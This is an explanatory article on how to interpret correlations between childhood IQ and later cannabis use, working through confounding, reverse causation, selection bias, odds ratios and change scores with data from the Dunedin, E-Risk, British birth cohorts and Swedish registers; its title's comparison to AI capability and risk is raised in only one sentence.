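# Reverse causation between childhood IQ and drug use, and what it implies for correlations between AI capability and risk

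## What a correlation between early IQ and later drug use can mean

Reverse causation occurs when the supposed effect in a correlation influences the supposed cause. In the much-studied case of cannabis and intelligence, heavy users score lower on IQ tests, on average, than non-users. The drug may have harmed them, but children with lower scores may also be more likely to start using it, or a hard upbringing may both lower a child's scores and lead that child to cannabis. Researchers cannot randomly assign teenagers to years of heavy use, so they have to separate these possibilities by other means. People who compare AI models and find that capability correlates with risky behaviour face a similar difficulty.

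In *Associations between adolescent cannabis use and neuropsychological decline*, Meier, Caspi and colleagues (2018) reported on 1,989 British twins in the E-Risk study. At 18, the 84 twins who met the criteria for cannabis dependence had an average IQ of 93.1, 7.4 points below the average of 100.5 for the rest.

An IQ score places a person among people of the same age. Test designers set the average at 100 and the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely the scores spread, at 15, so about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115. The gap in E-Risk is therefore about half an SD. If scores in both groups follow a bell curve with that SD, a dependent teenager picked at random would outscore a randomly picked non-dependent one a little more than a third of the time. Because the scale is relative, a person's IQ can fall without any loss of ability. A teenager who learns more slowly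 than others of the same age will drop in IQ even while answering more questions correctly every year.

E-Risk is a cohort study, which follows the same people over years and measures them repeatedly. The twins took IQ tests at ages 5, 12 and 18. Testing them only at 18 would have shown the same gap, but not when it appeared.

### Prediction, causation and four explanations

A low IQ score at age 12 can predict cannabis use at 18 without helping to cause it, because prediction requires only that the two are reliably correlated. A youth service could use the scores to decide where to send its drug workers without knowing why they predict drug use. Low IQ causes drug use if raising a child's IQ, while leaving the rest of the child's life alone, would make drug use less likely. A service that hoped to prevent drug use through extra tutoring would need that to be true.

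A correlation between low IQ and cannabis use can have four kinds of explanation. In the diagrams, each arrow points from a cause to its effect.

| Explanation | Diagram | Where the IQ gap should appear |
|---|---|---|
| The drug lowers IQ | cannabis use → low IQ | Only after use begins |
| Reverse causation | low IQ → cannabis use | Before use begins |
| A confounder | low IQ ← family disadvantage → cannabis use | Usually before use begins |
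| Selection bias | low IQ → staying in the study ← cannabis use | Only among the people studied |

A confounder is a factor that influences both of the correlated variables. In the diagram, "family disadvantage" stands for many possible confounders, including the parents' schooling, the neighbourhood, genes, and the mother's drug use during pregnancy.

Janousch, Grob and colleagues (2025), in *A Fine-Grained Longitudinal Study of Adolescent Cannabis Use*, sort the hypotheses differently. They divide harm from the drug into a concurrent effect, which accompanies active use and may fade with abstinence, and lasting damage to a developing brain. They treat reverse causation and confounding as a single hypothesis about prior vulnerability. This may be good enough for a doctor advising a patient, since under either explanation the drug did not cause the low score. But the difference matters a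 good deal for prevention, because tutoring might reduce drug use if low ability leads to it, and would probably do little if disadvantage causes both low ability and drug use.

The drug may lower IQ while low IQ also leads to the drug. There is no circle in this once the variables carry dates:

IQ at 12 → cannabis use at 15 → IQ at 18

A boy who is behind at school might start spending time with older smokers, take up smoking, and fall further behind because of it. Disadvantage at home could contribute to every step. Because these causes can operate together, evidence for one is not evidence against another. Finding that IQ was low before first use therefore does not rule out the possibility that the drug lowers it further.

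### What time order settles

Baseline IQ is measured before any drug use begins, so drug use cannot have lowered it. In E-Risk, only 19 children had tried cannabis by age 12, and those who would be dependent on it at 18 were already 5.6 IQ points behind. Most of their 7.3-point gap at 18 therefore existed before they started using cannabis.

An IQ gap that appears before any drug use doesn't distinguish reverse causation from confounding. For example, a family's poverty comes before both the child's first IQ test and first joint, so it can lower the score and encourage drug use. The low score would then predict drug use only because it is a marker of poverty. Separating the two explanations requires comparing children in similar circumstances.

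Knowing only that the drug use came before the test is much less informative. Janousch and colleagues studied a cohort of Zurich schoolchildren who reported their cannabis use six times between the ages of 11 and 24 and took cognitive tests once, at 24. More frequent use at 13 was associated with poorer memory at 24. Cannabis could have caused this, but the same people may already have had poor memories at ten, and the researchers acknowledge that nobody tested them then. As a partial substitute, they adjusted for educational attainment, which they recorded at 24. If cannabis cuts schooling short, this adjustment removes part of the harm they were trying to measure.

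Children who later use drugs sometimes start with higher test scores than those who don't. In *Longitudinal neurocognitive trajectories in a large cohort of youth who use cannabis*, Wade, Sullivan and colleagues (2026) analysed data on 11,036 Americans between the ages of 9 and 17. They estimate that those who took up cannabis were slightly ahead on most tests in late childhood, but improved more slowly and were behind by 17. If low ability had led to cannabis use, we would expect the users to have started behind. Wade and colleagues consider several explanations, including harm by the drug, a shared vulnerability to both drug use and slower development, and regression to the mean, the tendency of scores that were high partly by luck to drift back towards the average. The estimate of an early advantage may also be unreliable. The analysis counted everyone as a non-user until their first recorded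 use, and hardly anyone had used at nine or ten, so the estimate for those ages appears to rest largely on extending a fitted line backwards.

### How large a correlation a confounder can produce

A confounder on its own produces a correlation of a definite size, and the arithmetic is short. Express disadvantage, IQ and cannabis use in SDs from their averages, and suppose that disadvantage affects the other two as follows:

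IQ = *a* × disadvantage + other influences

use = *b* × disadvantage + other influences

Suppose also that the other influences are uncorrelated with disadvantage and with one another. The correlation is the average, over everyone, of the product of the two lines. Every term that contains an "other influence" averages to zero, and disadvantage squared averages to 1 because disadvantage is in SDs. This leaves *a* × *b*, the product of the two standardised paths.

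Suppose that IQ and cannabis use have no effect on each other, but each SD of disadvantage lowers IQ by 0.4 SD, or 6 points, and raises cannabis use by 0.3 SD. The correlation between IQ and use would then be −0.4 × 0.3 = −0.12, and people whose use is one SD above the mean would average 1.8 IQ points below the mean.

The two paths are invented, but their product is about the size of a real result. In E-Risk, the link between IQ at 12 and frequency of cannabis use at 18 was −0.11. That figure is a standardised regression coefficient, the number of SDs by which one variable differs for each SD of the other. It is very close to a plain correlation because the only other variable in the equation was sex. Moderate effects of family background would therefore be enough to account for it. But a direct effect of IQ on use of −0.11, with no confounder, would give the same figure, and so would a mixture,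 because the direct effect and the product of the two paths add together.

If researchers could measure disadvantage perfectly, they could compare equally disadvantaged children, and a correlation due entirely to confounding would disappear. Usually they have only a proxy, such as household income or a three-step scale of social class. Suppose the proxy correlates at 0.7 with actual disadvantage. Adjusting for it removes only about half of the −0.12 correlation, leaving about −0.06 even though neither IQ nor drug use affects the other. This remainder is usually called residual confounding, and it is the standing objection to any study that relies on adjustment alone.

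Adjustment can still change the conclusion substantially. Mokrysz, Landy and colleagues (2016), in *Are IQ and educational outcomes in teenagers related to their cannabis use?*, studied 2,235 teenagers from the Avon Longitudinal Study of Parents and Children (ALSPAC), a cohort from south-west England. They adjusted for ability before any cannabis use, cigarette and alcohol use, and childhood mental-health and behavioural problems. After these adjustments, teenagers who had used cannabis at least 50 times did not differ detectably in IQ at 15 from those who had never used it.

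A study can adjust for too much. A 2021 meta-analysis, *Intelligence quotient decline following frequent or dependent cannabis use in youth*, warns about tobacco in particular, because almost all cannabis users also use it and the effects of the two are hard to separate. A regression that holds smoking constant may also hold much of the cannabis use constant.

### Odds ratios and hazard ratios

Researchers commonly report an odds ratio when an outcome is yes or no, such as whether someone has used cannabis or left a study. The odds are the number of people with the outcome divided by the number without it, and the odds ratio is one group's odds divided by another's. A ratio of 1 means no difference. In E-Risk, 46% of boys and 30% of girls had used cannabis in the past year. The boys' odds were 46 to 54, or 0.85, and the girls' were 30 to 70, or 0.43, for an odds ratio of 1.98. Boys were only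 about one and a half times as likely as girls to have used cannabis, so reading 1.98 as "twice as likely" overstates the gap. The discrepancy is smaller when the outcome is rare.

A hazard ratio compares how quickly new cases arise in two groups of people who do not yet have a condition. Ishrat, Levey and colleagues (2026), in *Cannabis use, cognitive function and dementia risk in older adults*, followed the medical records of US veterans. Among those of European ancestry, the hazard ratio for dementia was 1.11, meaning that new diagnoses came 11% faster in veterans diagnosed with cannabis use disorder than in those without that diagnosis. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of values that fit the data reasonably well, ran from 0.97 to 1.26. Because this range includes 1, the records are compatible with no difference.

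### Selection bias

The remaining explanation is selection bias, a distortion that arises when the things being studied affect which cases are observed. *Collider scope* (Munafò, Tilling and colleagues, 2017) illustrates it with two coins and a bell that rings whenever at least one coin lands heads. The coins don't influence each other, but their results are correlated among the tosses that ring the bell, because if one coin shows tails, the other must show heads.

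The bell is a collider, a variable that two other variables both affect. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* explains that holding a collider constant introduces bias, whereas a confounder causes bias when it is not held constant. In a cohort study, the collider is often participation. Researchers cannot avoid holding it constant, because they can analyse only the people who came back.

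In an invented cohort of 2,000 children, half have higher IQ and half have lower IQ. In both halves, 40% later use cannabis, so IQ and cannabis use are unrelated. Lower IQ and cannabis use each make dropping out more likely.

| Group | At the start | Share who stay | Left in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher IQ, no cannabis | 600 | 80% | 480 |
| Higher IQ, cannabis | 400 | 60% | 240 |
| Lower IQ, no cannabis | 600 | 60% | 360 |
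| Lower IQ, cannabis | 400 | 30% | 120 |

Among those who stay, 33% of the higher-IQ group use cannabis, compared with 25% of the lower-IQ group. The odds ratio has fallen from 1 to 0.67. Dropout alone has created an association, and it runs against the usual finding because lower IQ now appears to go with less cannabis use. If lower IQ had actually raised the odds of use by half, an odds ratio of 1.5, the same dropout would have reduced it to exactly 1, and the researchers would have reported no association.

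The bias depends on the last row of the table. In *Relationship between collider bias and interactions on the log-additive scale*, Gkatzionis, Seaman and colleagues (2025) prove that selection changes an odds ratio only if the two traits interact, meaning that their separate effects on the chance of staying do not multiply. Low IQ alone reduces that chance by a quarter, from 80% to 60%, and so does cannabis alone. If the two effects multiplied, 45% of the lower-IQ users, or 180 people, would stay. Cannabis use would then be 33% in both groups, which underestimates how common the drug is but leaves the odds ratio at 1. In the table only 30% stay, so the odds ratio is multiplied by 30/45, or 0.67. Gkatzionis and colleagues derive the same condition for linear regression, the usual method when the outcome is a score such as IQ.

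Other kinds of selection can produce the familiar correlation between drug use and lower IQ even if the two are unrelated in the wider population. For example, a study might recruit cannabis users through treatment clinics and non-users through university noticeboards. Its participants would then be selected for either drug use or high ability, so the non-users would have higher IQs on average.

Real cohorts lose people unevenly. In a Finnish follow-up over 40 years, *No Clinically Relevant Memory Effects in Perinatal Hyperglycemia and Hypoglycemia*, each extra IQ point at age nine multiplied the odds of later taking part by 1.05, so 15 extra points about doubled them. Uneven loss on IQ alone would not change the odds ratio between IQ and cannabis use. Dropout would also have to depend on drug use, and it does not always. Among the 1,646 people in *Evidence That Transition from Health to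 Psychotic Disorder*, those who dropped out had lower IQs than those who stayed, but 39% of them had used cannabis at the outset against 37% of the rest, a difference well within chance. New Zealand's Dunedin Study, which reported an eight-point fall in IQ among persistently dependent users, has received attention partly because it kept nearly all its members. A similar fall could have gone undetected in cohorts with heavier losses if the worst-affected users dropped out.

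Munafò and colleagues found selection bias in ALSPAC. Across the full cohort, a genetic score for smoking was unrelated to whether mothers held a degree (odds ratio 1.01). In a sub-study of women who had given DNA samples on two occasions years apart, a group with fewer smokers and more graduates, the odds ratio was 1.20 (confidence interval 1.02 to 1.41). The two analyses differed only in which women they included.

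Selection may even help reverse the cannabis correlation. UK Biobank is a health study of half a million volunteers, who were between 40 and 69 when they joined; about 5% of the people it invited took part. Ishrat and colleagues found that members who had ever used cannabis scored 0.12 SD higher on a reasoning test than those who never had, after adjustment for education, income and other factors. Of the users, 63% had a college degree, against 44% of the non-users. Ishrat and colleagues attribute the advantage to residual confounding and selection, and note that heavier users did no better than light ones. "Ever used" also includes people who tried the drug once or twice decades earlier, who have little in common with a dependent 18-year-old. Another analysis of the same volunteers, *History of cannabis use and cognitive function in older adults*, found that current users did worse than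 former users on attention, executive function and processing speed. The drug's effects may wear off when people stop, or people with better attention and self-control may find it easier to stop.

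## Whether low childhood IQ predicts later drug use

Children with low IQ scores are more likely to use drugs later in some cohorts and less likely in others. The result depends largely on what researchers count as drug use. Adults who have merely tried cannabis, or used it in the past year, often had average or above-average scores as children. Men whose drug use brought them to a hospital or a court tended to have scored low. The simplest version of reverse causation, in which low IQ leads people to use drugs in general, fits only the finding about hospital and court cases.

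### Two British cohorts in which high scorers used more drugs

Researchers on the 1970 British Cohort Study tested children's IQ at 5 and 10 and asked them about drug use at 16 and 30. White and Batty analysed about 7,900 members of the cohort in *Intelligence across childhood in relation to illegal drug use in adulthood*. Compared with women who had scored in the bottom third at age five, those who had scored in the top third had 2.25 times the odds of using cannabis at 30 (confidence interval 1.71 to 2.97) and 2.35 times the odds of using cocaine. Men with high scores at five had higher odds of using amphetamines (odds ratio 1.46), ecstasy (1.65) and more than three drugs (1.57). The results were similar for scores at age ten.

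White and Batty's abstract labels these ratios "bottom vs top tertile" (thirds of the sample ranked by IQ), but the bottom third must be the reference group. The 2.25 therefore means that women with high childhood scores had higher odds of having used cannabis. The same abstract describes the association as positive and concludes that high childhood IQ may increase the risk of drug use. According to the press release, published by Medical Xpress as *High childhood IQ linked to subsequent illicit drug use* (2011), high-scoring women were more than twice as likely to have used cannabis as low-scoring women. White's summary for the UK Data Service, *Do smarter children avoid drug use later in life?*, also reports higher use among the higher scorers. The group named first usually goes on top of the fraction, so anyone who copies the abstract's label along with the number will report the finding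 backwards.

An odds ratio of 2.25 can make the difference in cannabis use sound larger than it is. About 16% of the women had used cannabis in the year before they turned 30. If 10% of the bottom third in IQ and 20% of the top third had used it, the odds would be 1 to 9 and 1 to 4, which gives a ratio of 2.25. In that case, 80% of the top third would not have used cannabis that year.

Higher childhood IQ also predicted drug use in an older cohort, born in 1958. White, Gale and Batty (2012), in *Intelligence quotient in childhood and the risk of illegal drug use*, studied 6,713 people who took an IQ test at 11 and reported at 42 which drugs they had ever used. Among the women, each additional SD of childhood IQ was associated with 1.30 times the odds (1.16 to 1.45) of having tried cannabis, 1.50 times the odds for amphetamines and 1.66 times for cocaine. The associations were weaker in men.

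The two cohorts' results, 1.30 and 2.25, are closer than they look, because the 1.30 is for a difference of one SD and the 2.25 compares the top third with the bottom third. If scores follow a bell curve, the average member of the top third is about 2.2 SDs above the average member of the bottom third. Over that distance, 1.30 per SD compounds to about 1.8.

To explain why clever children go on to take more drugs, White and Batty point to earlier research that found highly intelligent people to be keener on novelty, and clever children to be easily bored and sometimes bullied for being different. These explanations are suggestions, not results from the cohort. White reports that the association held independently of education and social class. If the main cause were university, where high scorers have free time and access to cannabis, adjusting for education should have removed most of the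 association.

### Trying cannabis and becoming dependent on it

"Ever used" and "used in the past year" both include people who tried cannabis only once, but the Dunedin Study allows a finer division. Meier, Caspi and colleagues (2012), in *Persistent cannabis users show neuropsychological decline from childhood to midlife*, followed New Zealanders born in 1972 and 1973. The participants took IQ tests between ages 7 and 13, before any of them used cannabis, and answered questions about the drug at 18, 21, 26, 32 and 38. The margins of error in the table are calculated from the size and spread of each group.

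| Cannabis use at the five interviews | People | Average childhood IQ | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never used | 242 | 99.84 | ±1.8 |
| Used, never dependent | 479 | 102.32 | ±1.2 |
| Dependent at one interview | 80 | 96.40 | ±3.1 |
| Dependent at two | 35 | 102.14 | ±5.7 |
| Dependent at three or more | 38 | 99.68 | ±4.3 |
| Regular use at one interview | 47 | 101.42 | ±4.1 |
| Regular use at two | 36 | 95.28 | ±3.5 |
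| Regular use at three or more | 41 | 96.00 | ±4.9 |

Regular use means at least four days a week. The last three rows divide the same cohort by a different measure, so many people appear in both halves of the table.

If low IQ led people into dependence, average childhood IQ should fall as dependence becomes more persistent. Instead, it rises, falls, rises and falls again across the groups. The 38 people with the most persistent dependence had about the same average childhood IQ as those who never used the drug. With so few people, though, their true average could easily be four points higher or lower. The average for the 35 people in the row above is similarly uncertain, and may be high by chance.

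Larger groups give a clearer result. The 153 people who were ever dependent had an average childhood IQ of 98.5, which is 3.8 points below the users who never became dependent. Chance would not often produce a gap that large. All users together averaged 101.4 and abstainers averaged 99.8, a difference well within chance. So in Dunedin, children who later tried cannabis did not have lower average scores than those who never did, but among those who tried it, the ones who became dependent already had lower scores in childhood.

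The gap is larger for regular use. The 77 people who used cannabis at least four days a week at two or more interviews had an average childhood IQ of 95.7, about four points below the abstainers and nearly seven below the occasional users. Dunedin's heaviest users therefore started out behind if "heaviest" is measured by days of use, but not if it is measured by diagnoses.

The groups also differ in sex, with men making up 39% of the abstainers and 82% of the most persistently dependent. This probably has little effect on their average IQs. In E-Risk, the British twin study, boys outscored girls by about two points at age 12, and a gap of that size in Dunedin would change the difference between the groups by less than a point.

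### The average across seven cohorts

*Intelligence quotient decline following frequent or dependent cannabis use in youth* pooled seven cohorts, including Dunedin and E-Risk, with 808 users and 5,308 controls. Users had taken cannabis weekly for six months, used it more than 25 times, or become dependent. Controls had used it fewer than five times. Before any of them started, the future users scored 0.151 SD lower than the controls, or a little over two IQ points. If there were no real difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 9% of the time (p = 0.091).

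The published confidence interval runs from −0.325 to 0.24, and the upper limit looks like a misprint for 0.024. An interval of this kind should extend equally far on both sides of the estimate, and the lower limit is 0.174 below it, so the upper limit should be about 0.023. The p-value also fits the narrower interval. With the correction, the data are compatible with anything from a five-point IQ disadvantage to practically no difference. The researchers conclude that there was "no evidence" of a difference at baseline, which understates a result that leans fairly clearly towards lower scores.

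The cohorts differ too much for their average to mean much. I², the share of the variation between studies that exceeds what chance in sampling would produce, was 78%. A two-point average can come from combining a cohort like E-Risk, where dependent teenagers had been more than five IQ points behind at age 12, with one where future users were level with everyone else, and it would not be accurate for either cohort.

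Follow-up in six of the seven cohorts also ended by about age 18. These cohorts can show who uses cannabis heavily at school, but not who starts at university or still uses it at 30, as some members of the 1970 cohort did.

### Abilities that pull in opposite directions

An IQ score combines several abilities, which may relate to drug use in different ways. *Adolescent cannabis use, change in neurocognitive function, and high-school graduation* (Castellanos-Ryan, Pingault et al., 2016) followed 294 young men from age 13 to 20. Poor short-term and working memory (the capacity to hold information in mind and work with it), measured before any of them had used cannabis, predicted starting earlier, and so did high verbal IQ.

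A boy with a large vocabulary and a weak working memory may have an ordinary IQ. If both traits lead him to try cannabis earlier, a study that records only his total score will miss their effect. Results for similar children could also differ between cohorts whose tests give different weight to verbal skill. The E-Risk researchers, for example, estimated IQ at age 12 from only two subtests, one of general knowledge and one of abstract patterns.

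The meta-analysis does not show the same split. Future frequent users scored about 0.16 SD lower on both verbal IQ and performance IQ, which covers non-verbal puzzles. However, the meta-analysis looked at frequent use, while Castellanos-Ryan and colleagues predicted the age at which boys started, and a talkative, curious boy may start early without ever becoming a heavy user. Their study had only 294 participants, all male, so the finding needs to be replicated before it can be relied on heavily.

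### What military and medical records show

Sweden's registers include far more people with serious drug problems than the few found in a cohort of a thousand or so. Until 2009, nearly all Swedish men took a cognitive ability test at about 18, when the army called them up, and a personal identification number links each man's result to his later hospital, court and death records. In *Cognitive ability and risk for substance misuse in men*, Latvala, Kuja-Halkola and colleagues used these records to follow 1,361,066 men for an average of 17 years.

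The army graded the men on a nine-step scale, with each step equal to roughly eight IQ points. For each step down, the rate at which men first entered the medical or death registers because of drugs rose by 46% (hazard ratio 1.46, confidence interval 1.45 to 1.48). This implies that the rate about doubles for each SD decrease in IQ. Adjusting for the occupation of the father or other household head and for whether the parents were immigrants lowered the ratio only to 1.44.

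The combined rate of alcohol and drug cases, which included convictions as well as illness and death, fell with every step up the IQ scale. It was 131 cases per 10,000 men per year in the lowest group, 48 in the middle group and 15 in the highest. These data don't show the British pattern, in which high scorers used more.

The age at testing is a weakness, because some of the men had surely smoked cannabis before 18 and their scores are therefore not a true baseline. Latvala and colleagues excluded men who already had a drug or alcohol event on record, and including them did not change the results, but registers do not record ordinary use. However, the rate keeps falling even among the top three groups, from 28 to 21 to 15. Early damage from drugs could hardly explain a difference between men who had all scored well above average.

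Registers also miss users who never come to anyone's attention. More able users may be better at avoiding the police, or may have friends and savings that keep a drug habit from leading to a hospital admission. If arrests were creating the association, it should be stronger for convictions than for medical events, but it was slightly weaker, with a ratio of 1.32 for convictions and 1.34 for medical events. Among men who use drugs equally heavily, the less able could still come to more harm, in which case low ability would predict the consequences of drug use better than the use itself.

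Family background explains part of the association. When Latvala and colleagues compared full brothers, the ratio for drug misuse fell from 1.46 to 1.36, so most of the association cannot come from things that brothers share completely, such as their parents' income. But brothers share only about half of the genes that vary between people, and the researchers attribute the association mainly to genes that influence both ability and misuse. They accept that low ability may also contribute directly.

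The same pattern appears for alcohol and for most mental disorders. *Measures of General Intelligence and Risk for Alcohol Use Disorder* covers 573,855 Swedish men from an earlier generation, among whom alcohol use disorder became steadily less common as IQ rose. In Norway, *Cognitive Abilities and Educational Attainment as Antecedents of Mental Disorders* linked the conscription tests of 272,351 men to diagnoses by their family doctors between the ages of 36 and 40. Men with higher scores had a lower risk of every disorder studied except bipolar disorder, and the association held when brothers were compared with each other. Whatever links low test scores to drug problems may also link low scores to many other problems.

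### Why the cohorts disagree

The distinction between trying a drug and becoming dependent on it resolves much of the conflict. In an invented example, half of high-scoring teenagers try cannabis and 5% of those become dependent, while 35% of low scorers try it and 12% of those become dependent. High scorers are then more likely to have used the drug (50% versus 35%) but less likely to be dependent on it (2.5% versus 4.2%). The Dunedin study found the same pattern within a single cohort, so differences between countries, generations or tests cannot explain it.

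Differences in how heavily people used drugs do not fully explain why the studies disagree. In E-Risk, cannabis users as a whole, not only dependent users, had lower childhood IQs than non-users. Most of these users were not heavy users, since only about 6% of the twins used cannabis weekly or more. But in the 1970 cohort, which also counted similarly light users, users had higher childhood IQs than non-users.

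The ages at which researchers asked about drugs don't seem to explain this. E-Risk stops at 18, whereas the British birth cohorts continued to 30 and 42. If low scorers start early and high scorers catch up in their twenties, the association should reverse with age. But in the 1970 cohort, White and Batty found that children who scored higher at ten were more likely to have used cannabis both by 16 and at 30.

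The remaining possible explanation is a difference between generations. Members of the 1970 cohort turned 16 in 1986, and the E-Risk twins did so around 2010. A drug can appeal at first to curious, well-read people and later become a way of coping, which would turn a positive association with IQ into a negative one. But the trend does not continue in the still younger American cohort that Wade and colleagues studied, where future users seem to have started with slightly higher scores, if that estimate is reliable. In Sweden the association with misuse hardly changed. The hazard ratio for alcohol and drugs together was 1.29 per step among men who took the paper tests in use until 1993, and 1.31 among those who took the computerised test that replaced them. Serious misuse may have kept the same relation to ability while the social meaning of occasional cannabis use changed, but none of these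 studies tests that directly.

The association between childhood IQ and later drug use differs by sex in some cohorts. The strongest positive associations come from British women, while the Swedish and Norwegian registers cover only men. But sex alone doesn't explain why the association is positive in some studies and negative in others. Men in the 1970 cohort who had scored high also used more amphetamines and ecstasy, and in E-Risk, Meier and colleagues found little evidence that the association between cannabis and IQ differed between boys and girls. No register study like the Swedish one includes women.

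High scorers may also be more willing to admit to drug use, or better at remembering it. The British cohorts relied on self-reports. For misreporting alone to produce an odds ratio of 2.25, it would have to be severe. If 20% of women in both the top and the bottom third had used cannabis, half of the low-scoring users would have had to deny it while every high-scoring user admitted it. Milder misreporting could account for part of the association. Drug tests would help, which is why Wade and colleagues combined self-reports with toxicology. But the Dunedin and E-Risk studies also relied on interviews and still found low childhood scores among some of the heavier users, so a general reluctance among low scorers to report drug use cannot have hidden the pattern in every study.

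Dropout could have pushed the British results in the direction they took, as it did in the invented cohort of 2,000 children. White and Batty had drug data for 68% of the people whose scores at age five made them eligible. For dropout alone to produce the ratio of 2.25, only 31% of the low-scoring users could have stayed if 70% of everyone else did. That imbalance seems too extreme, although a smaller one may have inflated the ratio. Dropout is less of a problem in E-Risk, where 93% of members took part at 18, and those who did not had scored about the same at age five as those who did. The Swedish researchers did not need anyone to return a questionnaire, so this kind of dropout cannot explain their result.

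### How little one child's score reveals

Even where low IQ does predict dependence, it says little about any particular child. In E-Risk, 4.2% of the twins were dependent on cannabis at 18. At 12, those who would become dependent had an average IQ of 94.95, and the rest averaged 100.56. If both groups follow bell curves with an SD of 15, the risk at any given score is easy to calculate:

odds of dependence at a given IQ = overall odds × (height of the dependent group's curve at that IQ ÷ height of the other group's curve)

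The overall odds of being dependent at 18 are 4.2 to 95.8, or 0.044. At an IQ of 85, the dependent group's curve is 1.37 times as high as the other group's, which raises the odds to about 0.06 and the risk to 5.7%. At an IQ of 115, it is 0.65 times as high, which lowers the risk to 2.8%. A child with an IQ of 85 therefore has about twice the risk of a child with an IQ of 115, but still has a 94% chance of not being dependent at 18.

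Suppose a youth service offered help to every 12-year-old who scored below 85. Out of 1,000 children, it would select about 154, of whom 11 would become dependent. Another 31 children whom it did not select would also become dependent, because children who score above 85 have a lower risk but are much more numerous.

The steeper gradient in Sweden improves the prediction, but less than one might expect. Only 20% of the men in the lowest of the nine groups had a drug or alcohol event on record by the end of the follow-up, compared with under 3% in the highest. The three lowest groups, about a fifth of all the men, accounted for 36% of those with an event, so nearly two-thirds of the cases came from men whose scores were slightly below average or higher.

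## Whether IQ falls after cannabis use begins

Testing people before and after they take up cannabis deals with low baseline IQ by subtraction. Each of a person's two scores is a sum:

IQ before use = stable influences + luck on the day

IQ after use = stable influences + effect of the drug + other changes since the first test + luck on the day

The change score is the second line minus the first, so the stable influences cancel, even if nobody measured them. A child who starts five points behind because of genes or a poor home, and stays five points behind, has a change score of zero. The other changes, such as leaving school early, drinking heavily or taking undemanding work between the two tests, remain in the score. If cannabis users do these things more often than other people, their average IQ may drop whether or not the drug harms them. Luck can also make the comparison misleading,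 in ways that depend on how people came to be users.

Schooling is the best documented of the changes that can happen between tests. Ritchie (2018) pooled 142 estimates of its effect on intelligence from 42 datasets covering more than 600,000 people. Many of the estimates came from settings where a change in the law or a birthday cut-off decided who got more schooling. An extra year raised scores by roughly 1 to 5 IQ points. Someone who leaves school two years early could therefore score 2 to 10 points lower than if they had stayed, even if they never used drugs.

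### The Dunedin cohort at 38

The best-known evidence that IQ falls after cannabis use comes from the Dunedin cohort of 1,037 New Zealanders. Meier and colleagues averaged each person's IQ scores from ages 7, 9, 11 and 13 and subtracted that average from the score at 38. They left out the age-13 score for the seven children who had tried cannabis by then. At 38, 96% of the surviving members took part, and 874 people had enough data for the main analysis.

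| Cannabis use between 18 and 38 | People | IQ at 38 | Change since childhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never used | 242 | 100.64 | +0.80 |
| Used, never dependent | 479 | 101.25 | −1.07 |
| Dependent at one interview | 80 | 94.78 | −1.62 |
| Dependent at two | 35 | 99.67 | −2.47 |
| Dependent at three or more | 38 | 93.93 | −5.75 |
| Regular use at one interview | 47 | 98.45 | −2.97 |
| Regular use at two | 36 | 93.26 | −2.02 |
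| Regular use at three or more | 41 | 90.77 | −5.23 |

The average IQ of the 38 people with the most persistent dependence fell from 99.68 to 93.93, while the average for people who never used cannabis rose slightly. Most of the drop was in the heaviest-using groups, but when Meier and colleagues left out those 38 people, more persistent dependence was still associated with a larger fall (p = 0.003).

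Scores fell on some parts of the IQ test but not on others. The most persistently dependent group lost 0.62 SD on a task that involves copying symbols quickly, 0.45 SD on vocabulary and 0.44 SD on explaining what two things have in common. It lost nothing on mental arithmetic, on arranging blocks to match a pattern or on spotting what is missing from a picture. Slower symbol copying could reflect a problem with attention or effort. The vocabulary loss is harder to explain that way, though a person who reads less for twenty years might well fall behind.

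The eight-point loss that newspapers reported comes from an even smaller group, the 23 people who were dependent at three or more interviews and had already been dependent before they were 18. They lost 0.55 SD on average. Given the figure for everyone dependent at three or more interviews, the 14 whose dependence began later must have lost only about 1.5 points on average. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about 2% of the time. Among people with one or two diagnoses, the difference between early and late starters was not statistically significant. The claim that cannabis is especially harmful to the adolescent brain, which has been influential in prevention campaigns, therefore relied heavily on data from these 37 people.

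Meier and colleagues also looked at 17 persistent users who had smoked cannabis at least weekly before age 18 but had since cut down, to a median of 14 days in the past year. Their IQ scores were still below their childhood level, so recent intoxication cannot fully explain the fall. People who started as adults showed no clear fall, whether or not they had cut down.

To check for other causes, the researchers repeated the analysis without people who had used cannabis in the past day or the past week, and then without those who had schizophrenia or a persistent dependence on tobacco, alcohol or hard drugs. Removing these groups one at a time hardly changed the result, but adjusting for all these factors at once weakened it considerably. The t statistic, which measures how many standard errors an estimate lies from zero, fell from 4.45 to 2.20. A result at least that strong would still arise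 by chance only about 3% of the time if there were no real association, but the finding is much less secure than the separate checks suggest.

Adjusting for years of education reduced the t statistic to 3.41, though Meier and colleagues accept that this adjustment may also remove some of the drug's harm from the estimate. IQ also fell among people with no more than a high-school education, where the most persistently dependent lost 0.48 SD and the never-users lost 0.03 SD.

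Friends and relatives also filled in a checklist about whether participants forgot errands, lost keys or were easily distracted. After adjustment for childhood IQ, the most persistently dependent group scored more than one SD worse than never-users on both memory and attention. This suggests that the lower test scores reflect something that matters in daily life. But the friends and relatives presumably often knew who smoked cannabis, and may have expected heavy smokers to be forgetful.

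Childhood tests help show whether a gap in adult IQ existed before cannabis use began. In the column for IQ at 38, people who used regularly at two interviews are 7.4 points below the never-users, and the most persistently dependent are 6.7 points below. The childhood tests show that 4.6 of the first group's 7.4 points were already missing in childhood, compared with 0.2 of the second group's 6.7. Without those tests, a researcher would conclude that the drug had harmed the first group slightly more. The Zurich study by Janousch and colleagues tested people only at 24, so the memory deficit it found could have mostly existed before cannabis use or mostly developed afterward.

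### Social class as an alternative explanation

*Correlations between cannabis use and IQ change in the Dunedin cohort* (Røgeberg, 2013) objects that childhood scores cannot protect against a confounder whose effect changes with age. Røgeberg proposed that school raises the IQ of children from poorer homes by giving them mental stimulation they do not get elsewhere, and that their scores drop after they leave. If the same children are more likely to start cannabis early and continue with it, heavy users will show a fall in IQ even if the drug is harmless.

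Røgeberg simulated a population in which this happened and cannabis had no effect. The simulation reproduced the associations that Meier and colleagues had reported, which showed that their results could arise without any harm from the drug and that the true effect "could be zero". It could not show that this had happened in Dunedin, because its outcome followed from its assumptions. Røgeberg wrote that it would be too strong to call the original results discredited, and suggested analyses of the real data that could settle the question.

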